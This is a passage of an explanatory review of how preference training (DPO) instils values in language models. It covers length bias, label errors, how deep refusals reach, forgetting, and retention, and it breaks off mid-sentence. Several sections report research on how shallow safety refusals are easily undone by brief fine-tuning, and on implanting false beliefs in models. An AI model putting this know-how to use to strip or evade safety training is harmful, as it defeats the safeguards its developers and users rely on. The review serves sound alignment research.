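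In the second test, on UltraFeedback, they swapped only the pairs that seemed mislabelled according to the reward model ArmoRM. They then compared the trained models with GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 general prompts, adjusting for answer length. The Mistral model's win rate rose from 15.1% to 15.4%, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's rose from 18.2% to 19.1%. They also tried label smoothing, which treats every label as only 60% likely to be correct. That made almost no difference for Mistral (15.2%) and slightly lowered Llama's win rate (17.7%).

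This is better evidence that labelling errors aren't the main problem, although a reward model can correct only the errors it recognizes. However, hard pairs did more damage in UltraFeedback, which contains known labelling errors, than in the cleaner Argilla dataset. Gao and colleagues also describe the very hardest pairs as "likely mislabeled". That description is compatible with their main claim if errors are common in the last few percent of the ranking and much rarer in the rest of the hard block. Several people could estimate the error rate directly by blindly relabelling a random sample of hard pairs.

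Win rates on general prompts may also miss errors that affect values. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) examined votes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. Users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance. Gao and colleagues' tests don't show whether correcting the hard pairs would have had a similar effect on safety.

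Whether those LMArena labels were errors is partly a moral question. The users recorded what they preferred, and the researchers decided that a model should not learn those preferences, a kind of decision they would not have to make when correcting the sum of two numbers.

### Length changes early

Unlike the giggling persona, answer length varies in every dataset. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) tracked a 2.8-billion-parameter model through two epochs of DPO on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human choices about helpful and harmless answers. Within the first 10% of an epoch, the model's answers became almost twice as long as the SFT model's. Its win rate, judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point. After that, the answers kept getting longer and the model kept moving away from its starting point, but the win rate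 did not improve.

The data contain only a slight preference for length. Chosen answers in HH-RLHF average 79.6 tokens, about 5% more than the 75.7 for rejected ones. The model exaggerated this preference, and its answers became much longer than both the chosen and the rejected answers in the dataset.

To find out what the model would learn without this shortcut, Park and colleagues added a term to the loss:

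loss = −log σ(margin + α(|y⁺| − |y⁻|))

Here |y⁺| and |y⁻| are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers in tokens, and α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 0.01, a pair whose chosen answer is 50 tokens longer starts with 0.5 inside σ instead of 0, so its weight in the gradient falls from 0.50 to 0.38. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62. Training therefore pushes the model less toward writing at length and more toward whatever makes a short answer better.

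With this correction, answer length barely changed early on, and the win rate improved steadily through both epochs. The final model beat the ordinary DPO model with answers little more than half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO quickly learns length and then fails to learn more complex features, which is consistent with gradient starvation. But GPT-4, the judge, is known to favour long answers, so the early peak in ordinary DPO's win rate may partly reflect this bias. The experiment also doesn't identify the more complex features, which could be accuracy or relevance and may not include any moral value.

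Another of their results suggests that the early-learned pairs are not simply those with longer chosen answers. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on the model's own answers. A model can therefore quickly start to write longer answers even though length is a poor guide to which dataset pairs have large margins.

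In separate reward models, length is much more closely linked to individual pairs. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and synthetic conversations (RLCD). For each training pair, they averaged the difference between the two answers' rewards over several epochs, excluding the first. They then grouped the pairs by this average and checked how often the longer answer was chosen in each group.

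Over a whole dataset, the longer answer is the recorded choice 56% to 63% of the time. It was chosen far more often in the pairs that the reward models got most confidently right, while the shorter answer was usually chosen in those they got most confidently wrong. Most pairs were in neither group and had an average difference near zero, which suggests that the models learned little from them. The nine Argilla pairs show the same pattern, with the childlike voice in place of length. The easiest pairs follow a simple rule, the worst errors are on pairs that contradict it, and the model has no clear preference on many of the rest.

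Singhal and colleagues also removed pairs until the chosen answer was the longer one as often as the shorter one. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance (50%). The model had apparently learned little besides length, although balancing also left it fewer pairs to learn from. On Stack, the balanced model still reached 61.9% and no longer favoured long answers, so it had learned something else about quality. On RLCD, the model still favoured long answers after balancing.

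These averages measure learning order less directly than Park and colleagues' checkpoints do. A pair can have a high average because the model learned it early or because its final margin was very large. The two experiments also used different data and kinds of reward. Together they make it likely that models often learn length early, but they don't show that every model sorts its preference pairs by length.

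### How much do preference datasets contain about values?

A model can learn a value from preference pairs only if the two answers in some of them differ in that value. Bhatia and colleagues found little such difference in most of the UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF pairs they examined. To choose the pairs, they took 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as abortion and immigration, and looked for similar prompts in the datasets. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. The distance between the two sets of probabilities in a pair is its value gap:

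value gap = √(Σ(pₛ − qₛ)²)

Here pₛ and qₛ are the probabilities of stance s for the chosen and rejected answers. If one answer certainly supports immigration and the other certainly opposes it, the gap is √2, or about 1.41. If one answer has probabilities of 0.7 for support, 0.3 for neutrality and 0 for opposition, and the other has 0.6, 0.4 and 0, the gap is about 0.14.

The method can detect large gaps in stance, because it found many in a synthetic dataset where the researchers had written the answers to disagree. Their claim that most pairs differ mainly in style has less support, because they report no count of stylistic differences and answers with similar stances could also differ in skill.

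The measure can also miss values that aren't positions on a public controversy. A classifier that detects positions on abortion or immigration would find no difference between the two answers about the father's cancer treatment. HH-RLHF includes many pairs about whether to help with a harmful request, and two answers can differ on that without taking opposite sides on a political topic.

Bhatia and colleagues cite three other audits as evidence that preference pairs contain little contrast in values, but each measured something different. In the first, *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), five annotators sorted 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF into seven categories of value. Two of these, "information seeking" and "wisdom/knowledge", accounted for 68% of the texts, while "justice and human/animal rights" accounted for 3%. The researchers then trained a classifier on these labels and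 applied it to the full dataset. The results for chosen and rejected texts were almost identical. Wisdom and knowledge accounted for 33.84% of chosen texts and 33.71% of rejected texts, and justice and rights accounted for 1.76% of each.

That result is weak evidence that the two sides express the same values, because the method would probably have produced it even if they differed. The classifier's input was limited to 128 tokens and combined each answer with the conversation before it, which is the same for both answers. The categories also describe a conversation's topic more than the position an answer takes. For example, a question about which branch of the US military has the most personnel counts as wisdom and knowledge. The audit is more useful as a count of topics. It suggests that only about 3,000 of the roughly 169,000 pairs in HH-RLHF concern justice or rights, and a model tends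 to learn rare patterns late.

Obi and colleagues also found chosen answers that they considered unethical. In one, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the assistant suggests changing the definition of "woman". The label may still be correct, because a chosen answer only has to be better than the rejected one. Even a correctly labelled pair can therefore teach a model to prefer an unethical answer.

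The second audit, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), examined the answers that people get to choose from. It surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about answers to everyday prompts and compared their choices with what 21 language models wrote. The comparison used two dimensions from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular values, and emphasis on security versus self-expression. People in every country varied widely on both. Almost all of the models' English answers were secular and favoured self-expression, a combination that matched only 41% of the human preference scores.

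Developers usually collect preference data by sampling a few answers from models and asking people to choose among them. Sets of four sampled answers included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. If a grieving user would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, but all four replies are secular, their choice can't record that preference, and the value won't appear in either the early-learned or the late-learned examples.

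The researchers also showed that this problem came from the data, not from a limit on what the models could learn. They asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values, which raised the share of answer sets with a traditional answer to 60%. DPO and three other methods then steered models towards each of the four values much better. A developer who saw only the first result might have concluded that traditional values are hard for models to learn.

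The third audit, by Movva and colleagues, gives the most reason to doubt that preference data contain almost nothing about values. To find out what raters reward in each dataset, they used sparse autoencoders, which break a text's numerical representation into features that people can often interpret. Many of the features they found are stylistic. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which applied a similar method to six datasets, found that just five to ten concepts, such as an answer having several paragraphs and headers, account for much of the preference signal.

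Different groups of raters reward different things. Reddit users prefer jokes and informality, while the annotators of HH-RLHF dislike them, so how early a model learns to prefer jokes probably depends on which raters supplied most of its data. The same could be true of values. When LMArena users vote against refusals, they express a preference about how a model should treat harmful requests. Refusals are easy to recognize from their first few words, so a model trained on enough of these votes would probably learn early to refuse less, even if its developers wanted the opposite.

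## What would make a value shallow or deep?

Researchers call a trained behaviour shallow for at least five reasons. Training may have changed only the first few words of the model's answers, or it may have changed the model's output but not its internal representations. A prompt alone may reverse the behaviour. The behaviour may fail to carry over to new situations, or it may disappear under later training. The same behaviour can be shallow in some of these ways and deep in others, and the learned step doesn't directly measure any of them.

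### How far into the answer the change reaches

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared models trained to refuse harmful requests with the base models they came from. Almost all the refusals opened in the same way. For example, on a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

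To find out where the models differed, the researchers gave both the same harmful answers and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their predictions at each token:

KL at position t = Σ p(token) · log(p(token) / p₀(token))

Here p is the trained model's probability for a possible next token, p₀ is the base model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the trained model gives one of them a probability of 95% and the base model gives it 5%, the divergence is 2.65. If the probabilities are 60% and 55%, it is 0.005. Qi and colleagues found much higher divergences at the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer had begun, the trained model's predictions for the rest were similar to the base model's.

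Such a small change can be enough because a base model can already continue a refusal. Starting the answers of the base model Llama-2-7B with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. For Gemma-7B, the share fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why training would stop there. When training raises the log-probability of a token, it pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. An opening word with a probability of 0.05 gets a push of 0.95, while a later word with a probability of 0.98 gets only 0.02. Lyu and colleagues turn this into a bound. If the base model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε, then at the start of training

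size of the gradient of the predictions at later positions < C√(2ε)

where C limits how strongly the weights can affect the token scores.

Their measurements support only a weaker version of this. In two Llama models, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening words but settled at around 0.5, not close to 1. The gradient can't exceed C/2 whatever the probabilities are, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/8. Later tokens probably get weaker, but not negligible, gradients on average.

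DPO may strengthen the effect, because all the tokens in a pair share the weight σ(−margin). If the opening words alone raise the margin enough, the whole pair loses most of its weight, and the model almost stops learning from the later words too. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives another reason. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters that affect early positions receive gradients from many terms of the loss.

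Outside safety training, the decisive words in an answer don't have to come first. *ConfPO* (2025) found that the least probable tokens have the largest gradients in preference training, and that training on these tokens alone worked better than training on all of them. In the pair about the father's cancer treatment, the least predictable word might come in the middle of the answer, where the model recommends either listening to him or persuading him. Refusals may be shallow in this sense mainly because their first words determine the rest of the answer, and this may not be true of answers that express other values.

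The learned step can't show how far into an answer a change reaches, because the margin adds up contributions from all the tokens. Five opening tokens that each contribute 0.08 would bring a pair to the threshold of 0.4, and so would 400 tokens that each contribute 0.001. Researchers could tell these cases apart by recording how much each position contributes to the margin, which would take no extra training.

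### Whether the internal representations change

A model can stop producing something and still keep the internal features that once produced it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured outputs and internal features separately in a transformer with 12.6 million parameters. They trained it on sequences from an artificial grammar in which every symbol had six interchangeable expansions, much like synonyms. They then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six.

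To measure behaviour, they counted how often the model's own sequences used a deleted expansion. The share started at one half and soon fell almost to zero. To measure representation, they replaced an allowed expansion in the input with a deleted synonym and compared the model's hidden states for the two inputs. A similarity of 1 means the model represents the two in the same way. The similarity stayed close to 1 for orders of magnitude more steps than the model took to stop writing deleted expansions. During that time, the model could still use deleted expansions in its input to predict what came next.

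The two changes also depended differently on the learning rate η. The behaviour changed over a number of steps proportional to 1/η, while the representation disappeared over a number proportional to 1/η². According to Luo and colleagues, the average gradient pushes steadily against writing the deleted expansions but has no consistent effect on their representation, which only the noise in the updates degrades. After t steps, a steady push has moved the weights by about ηt, while noise has moved them by about η√t. At a tenth of the learning rate, the behaviour would therefore take ten times as many steps to disappear and the representation a hundred times as many.

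A further test supports this account. The researchers changed the loss so that it stopped pushing against tokens that were already very unlikely. The use of deleted expansions then levelled off at a small value, but the representation still decayed on the same schedule.

The pattern also appeared in ordinary language. Luo and colleagues trained a 34-million-parameter model on a mixture of English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100, but its representation of French began to deteriorate only after step 100. It recovered its French immediately if bilingual training resumed by then, but relearned the language much less readily if training resumed later. In the artificial grammar, however, relearning slowed even while the representations were still intact, so an intact representation doesn't guarantee that a lost behaviour will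 return quickly.

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning and involved no values. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found a similar gap for a trait passed down through ten generations of models. The share of answers that expressed the trait fell by about 0.34, from 0.556 to 0.211. Readings of the trait from the models' internal activity fell by only 0.11 to 0.18, on a scale where the original model scores 1.

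The effect of preference training on representations can vary. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) reports that a few directions of internal activity reproduced most of DPO's effect in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which fits the idea that DPO mostly redirects existing features. But *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) found that DPO made preferences harder for a linear classifier to detect in the internal activity of two other models. A model can evidently get better at producing preferred answers while its internal distinction between preferred and non-preferred ones becomes less clear.

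The learned step depends only on output probabilities, so it would reflect the fast change in behaviour but not the slow change in representation. An early learned step may even indicate that the representation existed before preference training, since high distinguishability at the start speeds up learning.

### How easily a prompt can change it

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, classified values by the least intensive method that could shift them. They used ten broad values from Schwartz's theory in social psychology, such as power, tradition and benevolence, and scored models on them with 242 questions from the World Values Survey. For two small models, they considered prompting first, then asking the model to reason step by step, then fine-tuning. They counted a method as sufficient if it shifted the value by more than a threshold based on typical differences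 between countries. If none was sufficient, they concluded by elimination that the value needed further pretraining.

Across the 20 combinations of two models and ten values, prompting was enough in 13, while 2 required step-by-step reasoning, 4 required fine-tuning and 1 (tradition in Qwen2.5-7B) required pretraining. In the paper's validation table, the counts are 12, 2, 5 and 1 because one of Llama's values is listed under fine-tuning instead of prompting.

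The researchers then checked the classes on another dataset, and 14 of the 20 values (70%) stayed in the same class. A rule that called every value easy to change would have been right 85% of the time, because prompting was enough for 17 of the 20 on the new data. Of the five values first classed as requiring fine-tuning, only one still did.

The paper describes power as deeply rooted, but this is especially doubtful because the paper also lists power among the values that context sways most and reports that a prompt raised it from 0.44 to 0.85 in Qwen2.5-7B. Tradition is the only value that resisted prompting in both models and on both datasets.

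Resisting a prompt is also different from resisting training. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and its effect ends with the conversation. If a model defends tradition after a user asks it to play a village priest, it has followed an instruction, and its answers to the next user may be unchanged.

The learned step counts the updates needed to move a model towards the chosen answer, so it measures how easily the model can be changed. By this measure, early-learned preferences look shallow. In Im and Li's simplified version of DPO, a preference that is quick to teach should also be quick to remove by swapping the labels. Teaching and removal are less symmetrical in real models such as Olmo, but the reasoning still shows that a preference learned early is not necessarily deep.

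### How widely it generalizes

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment on how values spread. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, they trained models on one value at a time and measured how the others changed. They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its models. For 49 of these, they found enough pairs in public preference datasets to build a set of 4,000 in which one answer clearly fitted the value better. They fine-tuned four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on examples unrelated to any of the values, then trained them separately on each set with DPO. In parallel runs, they used SFT on synthetic answers instead.

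They tested every trained model on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommended different actions. If a is the model's adherence to value v₂ before training on value v₁, and a′ is its adherence afterwards, then

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if adherence rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls

A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 closes a quarter of the remaining gap and scores 0.25. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 scores −0.5.

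The average score on the trained value ranged from 0.26 to 0.42, depending on the model and method. Training also had smaller but still considerable side effects on other values. In the DPO runs on Qwen3-8B, the average score was 0.33 for the trained value, and the average change in the others, ignoring direction, was 0.18. In the most extreme case, training on one value reduced the model's adherence to another by 79%.

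The similarity of two values' descriptions hardly predicted whether the values would move together, with a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects. The best predictors, which used the model's internal activity on answers that supported or opposed each value, reached 0.45. The pattern of side effects was much the same in all four models after DPO, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93. The correlations between DPO and SFT were only 0.58 to 0.69, so how a value spreads seems to depend more on the training method and its data than on the model.

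A value that spreads widely is not always deep. Several of the 66 values, such as avoiding padding or fixing only the code the user asked about, are closer to styles or skills. If training on honesty also makes a model more abrupt, the effect is broad, but few people would call that abruptness a deeper commitment to honesty.

A more demanding test is whether a model follows a value or a surface feature that accompanies it. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) showed models up to 40 choices by an imaginary user. For example, the user might always prefer an option that avoided harm and used formal language to one that promoted justice and used informal language. The models then had to predict whether the user would prefer an option that avoided harm in informal language or one that promoted justice in formal language. On average, the nine models followed the value only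 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The examples were in the prompt and the models' weights did not change, so the result shows which pattern models infer from choices, not which one DPO teaches them.

Learning order contains some information about generalization, because a model can learn a held-out pair early only if training on other pairs carries over to it. But this can happen as easily through a shared style as through a shared value, so a test like Liu and colleagues' conflict scenarios would still be needed to find out whether the preference affects the model's behaviour elsewhere.

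### How much survives later training

The sense of "deep" that matters most to developers is probably retention, the share of a trained change that survives when the model later trains on something else:

retention = (rate after later training − rate before preference training) / (rate after preference training − rate before preference training)

A retention of 1 means that the whole change survived, and 0 means that none of it did. The number means little without a description of the later training, because 0.5 after 300 cooking questions is much worse than 0.5 after 300,000 varied tasks. Learning order might predict retention, but only experiments that continue training can show whether it does.

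A value can be deep in other senses and still be easily lost in later training. Suppose developers train a model with pairs in which it declines to help people spy on their partners' phones. They then test it on 500 harmful requests of other kinds, such as forging a prescription or stealing from an employer. The model refused 20% of these before training and refuses 85% afterwards. When the developers fine-tune it on a few hundred recipes and programming answers, all of which start helping in the first sentence, its refusal rate falls to 30%.

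| Sense of depth | What the developers measure | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the answer | share of the margin that comes from the first five tokens | 90% | shallow |
| Internal representation | accuracy of a linear classifier at separating harmful from harmless requests, after the recipes | 95%, as before | deep |
| Ease of change | refusal rate when a prompt tells the model to be as helpful as possible | 40%, down from 85% | shallow |
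| Generalization | refusal rate on unfamiliar harmful requests | 85%, up from 20% | deep |
| Retention | (30 − 20) / (85 − 20) | 0.15 | shallow |

One mechanism can explain all of these results. The model represented harmful requests as a group before training began, and training linked that group to a few opening words. The habit spread widely because the link covered every kind of harmful request, and the recipes could undo it quickly because it involved only a few words. If the 300 test pairs in Gao and colleagues' experiment had included pairs like these, they might well have been among the first the model learned.

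### Which senses have researchers measured together?

The connection between position and retention has the best evidence. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples that contradicted its safety training, and the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. The updates changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens. When the researchers limited how far fine-tuning could shift those predictions, the model retained its refusals better. Because this was an intervention, it shows that the opening words are part of the reason refusals are so easy to lose.

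In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured both how far into an answer the effect of training reached and how well it generalized. They sorted pairs of safe and unsafe answers from easy to hard for the model and trained on them in stages. Compared with ordinary DPO, this lowered the rate of harmful answers on unfamiliar benchmarks by 13.6 percentage points, and the effect of training reached beyond the first few tokens. But the method also replaces the reference model between stages, so the order of the data may not be the only cause.

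Judging a value's depth by its position in the answer can give the opposite result from judging it by the model's internal representations. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models partway through harmful answers, where refusal training has the least effect on what they write. The further an answer had gone, the more clearly the models' internal activity marked it as harmful, at least when the researchers inserted the special tokens that normally open the assistant's turn and measured the activity there.

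Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 64 different sets of six values, then put a reply that violated those values into the conversation. Models kept to their values more often when the six had similar internal representations, with a rank correlation of 0.43.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) combines the most complete set of tests so far, but for facts rather than values. It implanted false facts in language models by several methods and tested each method for generality, robustness and internal representation. One form of fine-tuning did well on all three, while prompting and direct edits to the model's weights produced beliefs that collapsed under scrutiny or were not implanted reliably. The paper leaves normative beliefs to later work. A similar study of values, which nobody seems to have published, could take a few hundred value-type pairs, record the step at which the model learns each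 one during DPO, and then run all five tests on the finished model.

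## Are late-learned examples forgotten first?

Image classifiers usually forget late-learned examples first when they train on something else. Language models show the same tendency, but more weakly. Whether this holds for preference pairs is unknown, because nobody seems to have published an experiment that ranks pairs by when the model learned them and then tracks which ones it forgets as it trains on unrelated data.

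Whether late-learned examples are forgotten first may also depend on the later training, since a preference that survives one kind of data may not survive another. Training on unrelated data, such as recipes, has no consistent effect on an earlier preference. Training on random labels moves the model towards indifference between the two answers, and training on reversed labels moves it towards the answer it learned to reject.

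### How a threshold can create the pattern

Suppose a model learns one preference pair early and another late, and ends preference training with a margin of 1.5 on the early pair and 0.5 on the late one. Fine-tuning on recipes then lowers both margins by 0.3, to 1.2 and 0.2. If a pair counts as forgotten when its margin falls below the learned-step threshold of 0.4, the model has forgotten only the late-learned pair, even though both margins fell by the same amount.

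Most late-learned pairs have small final margins, because the step at which a pair is learned closely tracks the size of its final margin. Damage that affected every pair equally would therefore still produce a "last learned, first forgotten" pattern. Measuring forgetting in other ways can lead to different conclusions.

| Early-learned pair | Late-learned pair | Which lost more margin? | Which lost a larger share? | Which fell below 0.4? |
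|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 → 1.2 | 0.5 → 0.2 | neither | late (60% against 20%) | late |
| 1.5 → 0.9 | 0.5 → 0.3 | early | neither (40% each) | late |
| 1.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.3 | early | early (67% against 40%) | late |

In the last row, the early-learned pair loses more by both of the continuous measures, yet the model still "forgets" only the late-learned one.

The threshold is the right measure for some purposes, such as when a developer wants to know which behaviours will stop working first, whatever the reason. But crossing it first doesn't show that the model held the preference less firmly. To test that, researchers would need pairs that have equal final margins but were learned at different steps, and such pairs are probably scarce.

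Guessing causes a similar problem on multiple-choice tests. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) counts a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before a stage of training and incorrectly afterwards, and adjusts the count for chance. A model that guesses both times on four-option questions will go from right to wrong on about 19% (0.25 × 0.75) without forgetting anything. Models presumably guess most on questions they never properly learned, so without the adjustment the hardest questions would appear to be forgotten most often.

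### Image classifiers

Networks forget some examples while still training on them. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) checked each training image whenever it came up in a batch, and recorded a forgetting event if the network got it wrong after classifying it correctly the time before. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, 31% of the images had no forgetting events in any of five runs. On a set of handwritten digits, 92% had none. The later a network first classified an image correctly, the more forgetting events the image tended to have (rank correlation 0.56).

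That relationship is moderate, and it concerns instability during learning more than lasting loss, since the network soon sees the same image again. Another experiment by Toneva and colleagues comes closer to measuring lasting loss. They trained a network alternately on 5,000 images with no forgetting events (unforgettable) and 5,000 with at least one (forgettable), for 20 epochs at a time. Training on the unforgettable images made the network lose many of the forgettable ones, while training on the forgettable images did little harm to the unforgettable ones. Apparently the forgettable images contained most of what the network needed for the unforgettable ones, but not the reverse.

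Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, ran the core test on images. They split the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into two halves and trained ten networks for 100 epochs on the first half, then for 100 epochs on the second. They measured an image's learning speed as the share of the first 100 epochs in which a network classified it correctly. Learning speed had a correlation of 0.995 with the share of networks that remembered the image at the end.

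The relationship between learning speed and remembering is surely weaker for individual images. Hacohen and Tuytelaars sorted the images into eleven possible groups by how many of the ten networks remembered them, then averaged the learning speeds within each group. Averaging removes most of the scatter. They also counted an image as remembered only if the network classified it correctly at the end of both stages, so images that no network ever learned count as not remembered, even though no network forgot them. These images have the lowest learning speeds, so they strengthen the correlation.

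Their epoch-by-epoch records are better evidence. The networks often started misclassifying slowly learned images as soon as the second stage began, but mostly kept classifying quickly learned ones correctly throughout. The same pattern held when the researchers mixed some of the old images into the second stage. As the share of old data available rose from 4% to 12% to 40%, the networks retained images they had learned more and more slowly, but the fastest-learned ones were still the least likely to be forgotten. The researchers could therefore have used a training log to predict which images were at risk, but not to explain why, because an image also has to cross a threshold to be classified correctly, and slowly learned images may have started closer to it.

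### Late for different reasons

A network can be slow to learn an example because its label is wrong, because few other examples resemble it, or because the pattern is complex. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) found that these three kinds of examples differ greatly in how the network forgets them. They trained a network on one half of a dataset until it classified every example in that half correctly, then continued training it on the other half. The second-split forgetting time of an example from the first half is the epoch in this second stage after which the network never classifies it correctly again.

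The researchers gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 images a random wrong label. The network learned many of these mislabelled images at the same time as correctly labelled ones but forgot them much faster. To test complex examples, the researchers mixed CIFAR-10 photographs with handwritten digits, which are far easier to learn. The network learned many of the photographs as slowly as the mislabelled images but rarely forgot the photographs with correct labels. To test rare examples, the researchers built classes out of subgroups of 32 to 500 images. Smaller subgroups took longer to learn, but subgroup size was a poor predictor of how soon the network forgot them. In a simulation with artificial data, the network forgot rare examples slowly and complex ones not at all.

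Forgetting time was therefore much better than learning time for finding wrong labels. In a random pair of CIFAR-10 images, one mislabelled and one correctly labelled, forgetting time identifies the mislabelled one 94% of the time, compared with 74% for learning time. Forgetting time was also more consistent between random seeds, with a correlation of 0.81 against 0.52. The method also worked on text. Maini and colleagues trained a language model on two halves of a set of film-review sentences and listed ten of the sentences it forgot soonest. All ten had wrong labels, such as "Lacks depth" marked as positive.

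How quickly the network forgets an old example depends on what the second half of the data contains. As with influence, an update on new examples raises the loss on an old one when their gradients point in opposite directions. If the old example is a photograph of a cat labeled "dog", the second half contains many correctly labeled cats, so the loss on the old example rises quickly. If the old example belongs to a rare subgroup, the second half contains almost nothing like it, and the network forgets it only slowly, through drift. If it is complex but belongs to a large subgroup, the second half contains more examples like it, so the network keeps learning it.

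So the finding about complex examples depends on the two halves coming from the same source. If the second half were a set of recipes, training on it would not reinforce a model's ability to add or to weigh a patient's wishes, and complex examples might then be forgotten as easily as any others. The learning rate also matters. Maini and colleagues note that with a very small learning rate, the network can learn the second half without forgetting the first, while a very large one can make it forget everything.

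The distinction matters for the 20 pairs about respecting a patient's refusal of treatment. If no other pairs in the dataset bear on the question, these pairs are merely rare, and the model should forget them slowly during further training on similar data. If 5,000 other pairs reward urging the patient to continue, the model should forget the 20 pairs quickly, as it would mislabelled ones, even though their labels are right. The model could learn the 20 pairs equally late in both cases.

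Models may be especially likely to forget pairs that contradict a shortcut. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from aeroplanes, the images it forgot first included aeroplanes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones. The network had evidently relied on the background. In a preference dataset where kinder answers are usually longer, the counterparts would be pairs in which the kinder answer is shorter. A model that keeps training on data with the same shortcut may forget these pairs before the ones it can get right by length alone.

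### Unrelated data

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) provide the best per-example evidence of forgetting in a language model later trained on unrelated data. They fine-tuned the public SFT version of OLMo-2-7B on 52 million tokens of chemistry text, and measured its loss on 50,000 examples from its original SFT data before and after. They recorded how much each example's loss rose rather than whether it crossed a threshold, so the threshold problem doesn't arise.

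The loss rose most on examples that the base model had predicted poorly. The SFT model was still worse at those examples, but that doesn't fully explain the pattern. Among examples with the same loss after SFT, the model forgot those the base model had predicted poorly about four times as much as those it had predicted well. The pattern also held within each source of training data, so it doesn't reflect a difference between sources such as mathematics and conversation.

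However, matching examples on their loss after SFT means that the unfamiliar ones must have improved more, so they have more improvement to lose. Suppose SFT lowers the loss on a familiar example from 1.2 to 1.0 and on an unfamiliar one from 1.8 to 1.0. If chemistry training then undoes a quarter of each improvement, the losses rise by 0.05 and 0.2, a fourfold difference, even though retention is 0.75 for both. Feng and colleagues did not report their results as shares of the improvement, so the model may have retained about the same share of what it learned from both kinds of example.

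Familiarity also differs from an early place in the learning order, since a pair the model already gets right can come late or never cross the threshold. Such a pair could still be highly durable. The result does fit Feng and colleagues' main finding that a model keeps a skill better if some of the relevant data was already in pretraining.

#### Safety tasks and other tasks

Whole tasks also differ in how easily they are forgotten. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on pairs of tasks in both orders. The three safety tasks were recognizing toxic statements, answering questions without relying on social stereotypes, and responding well after an unsafe remark. The three capability tasks were school science and two sets of common-sense questions. All six had the same number of examples. In each of the nine combinations, the safety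 task lost more accuracy when trained first than the capability task did. The average loss was 18 percentage points for safety tasks and 4 for capability tasks. Training on science questions after the stereotype task lowered accuracy on the stereotype task by 43 points, while the reverse order lowered science accuracy by only 1 point.

Some of the other gaps are due in large part to another form of the threshold problem, since a task that the model barely learned has little accuracy to lose. In one combination, accuracy fell by 38 points on recognizing toxic statements but only 9 points on a set of yes-or-no common-sense questions. The model had reached 91% on the first task and 61% on the second, and guessing would give about 50% on each. As a share of accuracy above chance, the losses were 92% and 84%.

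Ung and colleagues also found that the model forgot some parts of a safety task more than others. After each of the three capability tasks, its ability to recognize toxic statements fell furthest for statements about Muslims. In the worst case, accuracy for one group fell by 10 points more than the average. The ranking of groups was fairly similar after different capability tasks. The training data contained equal numbers of examples about each group, so rarity in the fine-tuning data can't explain the pattern, but differences in pretraining might. The study didn't record how early the model learned to recognize toxicity towards each group. With that data, it could have directly tested whether learning order predicts forgetting for something close to a value.

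Newer models also show such losses, but the amounts vary widely. *CapTrack* (2026) reports that behavioural preferences, such as how much information a model gives, were forgotten most noticeably after further training. Instruction fine-tuning on legal data reduced the coverage of answers by 0.9% in Qwen models, 14.1% in Llama models and 18.5% in Gemma models.

#### Why half-learned examples might be different

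If later training moves the weights by δ, the loss on an earlier task or example changes by approximately

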